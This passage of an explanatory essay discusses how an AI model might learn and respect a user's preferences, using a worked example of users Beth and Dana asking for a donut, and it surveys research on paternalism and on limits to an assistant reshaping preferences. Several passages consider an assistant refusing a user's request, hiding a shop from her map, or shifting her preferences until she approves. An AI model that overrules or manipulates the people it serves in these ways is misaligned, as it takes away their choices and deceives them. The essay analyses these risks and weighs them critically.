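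The learner could also study how Beth's brain produces her behaviour. This might reveal a desire that never affects anything she says or does, or two desires with no fact about which matters more. Christiano thinks progress in cognitive science is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined than to answer it.

A system that aimed only to prevent disasters would avoid much of the problem. It may only need to understand the few human limitations that could lead to disasters, and people agree far more about disasters than about everyday choices like lunch. But such a system would not learn everything a person wants, and this approach does not settle how to respond to Tuesday's request.

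### When a pleasure is only a pleasure

An assistant designed to protect people from temptation may also interfere with pleasures that need no correction. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right to limit it, but the child isn't making a mistake, because the chocolate she wants really is pleasurable. Calling her wish an error would make overruling her look like helping her get what she wanted.

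Suppose another customer, Dana, asks for a donut outside the same shop. She will enjoy it at the time and feel good about it afterwards, so it is worth 15 to her in total, and lunch is worth 10. The assistant can't tell whether its user is like Beth or like Dana. By the long-run criterion, refusing the donut and sending the user to lunch leaves Beth 10 units better off and Dana 5 units worse off, so refusing is better on average if the chance that the user is like Beth is above one in three. If being overruled also makes a user 4 units worse off, that chance has to be above three in five.

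If the assistant always sends Dana to lunch, it will never see her enjoy a donut without regret, so it could go on believing indefinitely that she is like Beth.

Some corrections are much safer. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, Infante and colleagues see little objection to assuming that customers would rather pay less. An assistant that finds a cheaper tariff doesn't have to weigh one pleasure against another. Bernheim and Rangel would also allow much more intervention for young children and people with severe dementia, since nearly all their choices may rest on misunderstandings. They suggest using the choices of similar people with sound judgement as a guide. Wanting a donut doesn't suggest that Beth or Dana has such widespread misunderstandings.

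How the assistant intervenes matters too. Infante and colleagues discuss work by Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, who distinguish rational persuasion from using flaws in people's decision-making to steer them. Beth can still decide for herself if the assistant reminds her of her plan to have lunch, but if it removes the donut shop from her map, she may have lunch without having made a decision.

But an assistant can't entirely avoid influencing her. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue for gentle steering of this kind, point out that a cafeteria has to put some food at the front of the counter. Similarly, an assistant that lists two roads has to put one first.

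### When the assistant changes what she wants

An assistant's suggestions may change Beth's preferences as well as her choices. After a year of taking the long road, she might come to enjoy the walk or lose her taste for donuts. Her behaviour would then partly reflect the assistant's influence, and a learner that treated her preferences as fixed would misinterpret it.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose treating preferences as changing along with the rest of the world, partly in response to what the assistant does. The assistant would try to improve the person's well-being within several limits on how it may change her. The workshop paper sketches this framework and reports no experiments.

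One limit is reflective endorsement, which requires that the person largely approves of what happened when she looks back at the end of some period. An assistant could satisfy this by changing her until she approved. A second limit, bounded influence, is meant to prevent that by comparing her expected preferences with those under a baseline, such as having no assistant, and adding up the differences over time.

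Suppose Beth would normally keep valuing lunch 10 units more than a donut. An assistant that promotes donuts reduces the gap to 9 in the first week, 8 in the second and 7 in the third. The differences from the baseline are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6 and would exceed a limit of 5 on total influence. Kanwal and Tran add a second cap meant to control the speed of change, but their formula applies it to the distance from the baseline at each moment. A cap of 2 would therefore rule out the third week, even though Beth's preferences never moved by more than 1 unit in a week.

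The choice of baseline is another judgement about value. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing the assistant with no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences are already developing in a harmful way, as in addiction. To determine when to use a different baseline, the assistant would need to identify which of that person's wishes are part of the problem.

Kanwal and Tran also summarise earlier work by Carroll and colleagues, who found that existing methods already implicitly favour different moments in a person's life. IRL favours the preferences people had when they gave demonstrations, training on human feedback favours their later judgements, and many recommender systems favour what engages them now. Carroll and colleagues considered allowing only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences involved. Kanwal and Tran say this rule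 is so cautious that it would probably often recommend doing nothing. The Pareto criterion failed to help Beth on Tuesday for much the same reason.

When it is unclear what someone wants, Kanwal and Tran suggest that an assistant should protect her ability to shape her own future by keeping her options open. A commenter on Christiano's essay proposes a similar default. This is sensible for Dana, who loses nothing by having a donut shop on her route. But it could mean sending Beth down the short road, when she takes the long one so that the donut won't be an option. Protecting her ability to choose therefore has to include letting her limit her own options.
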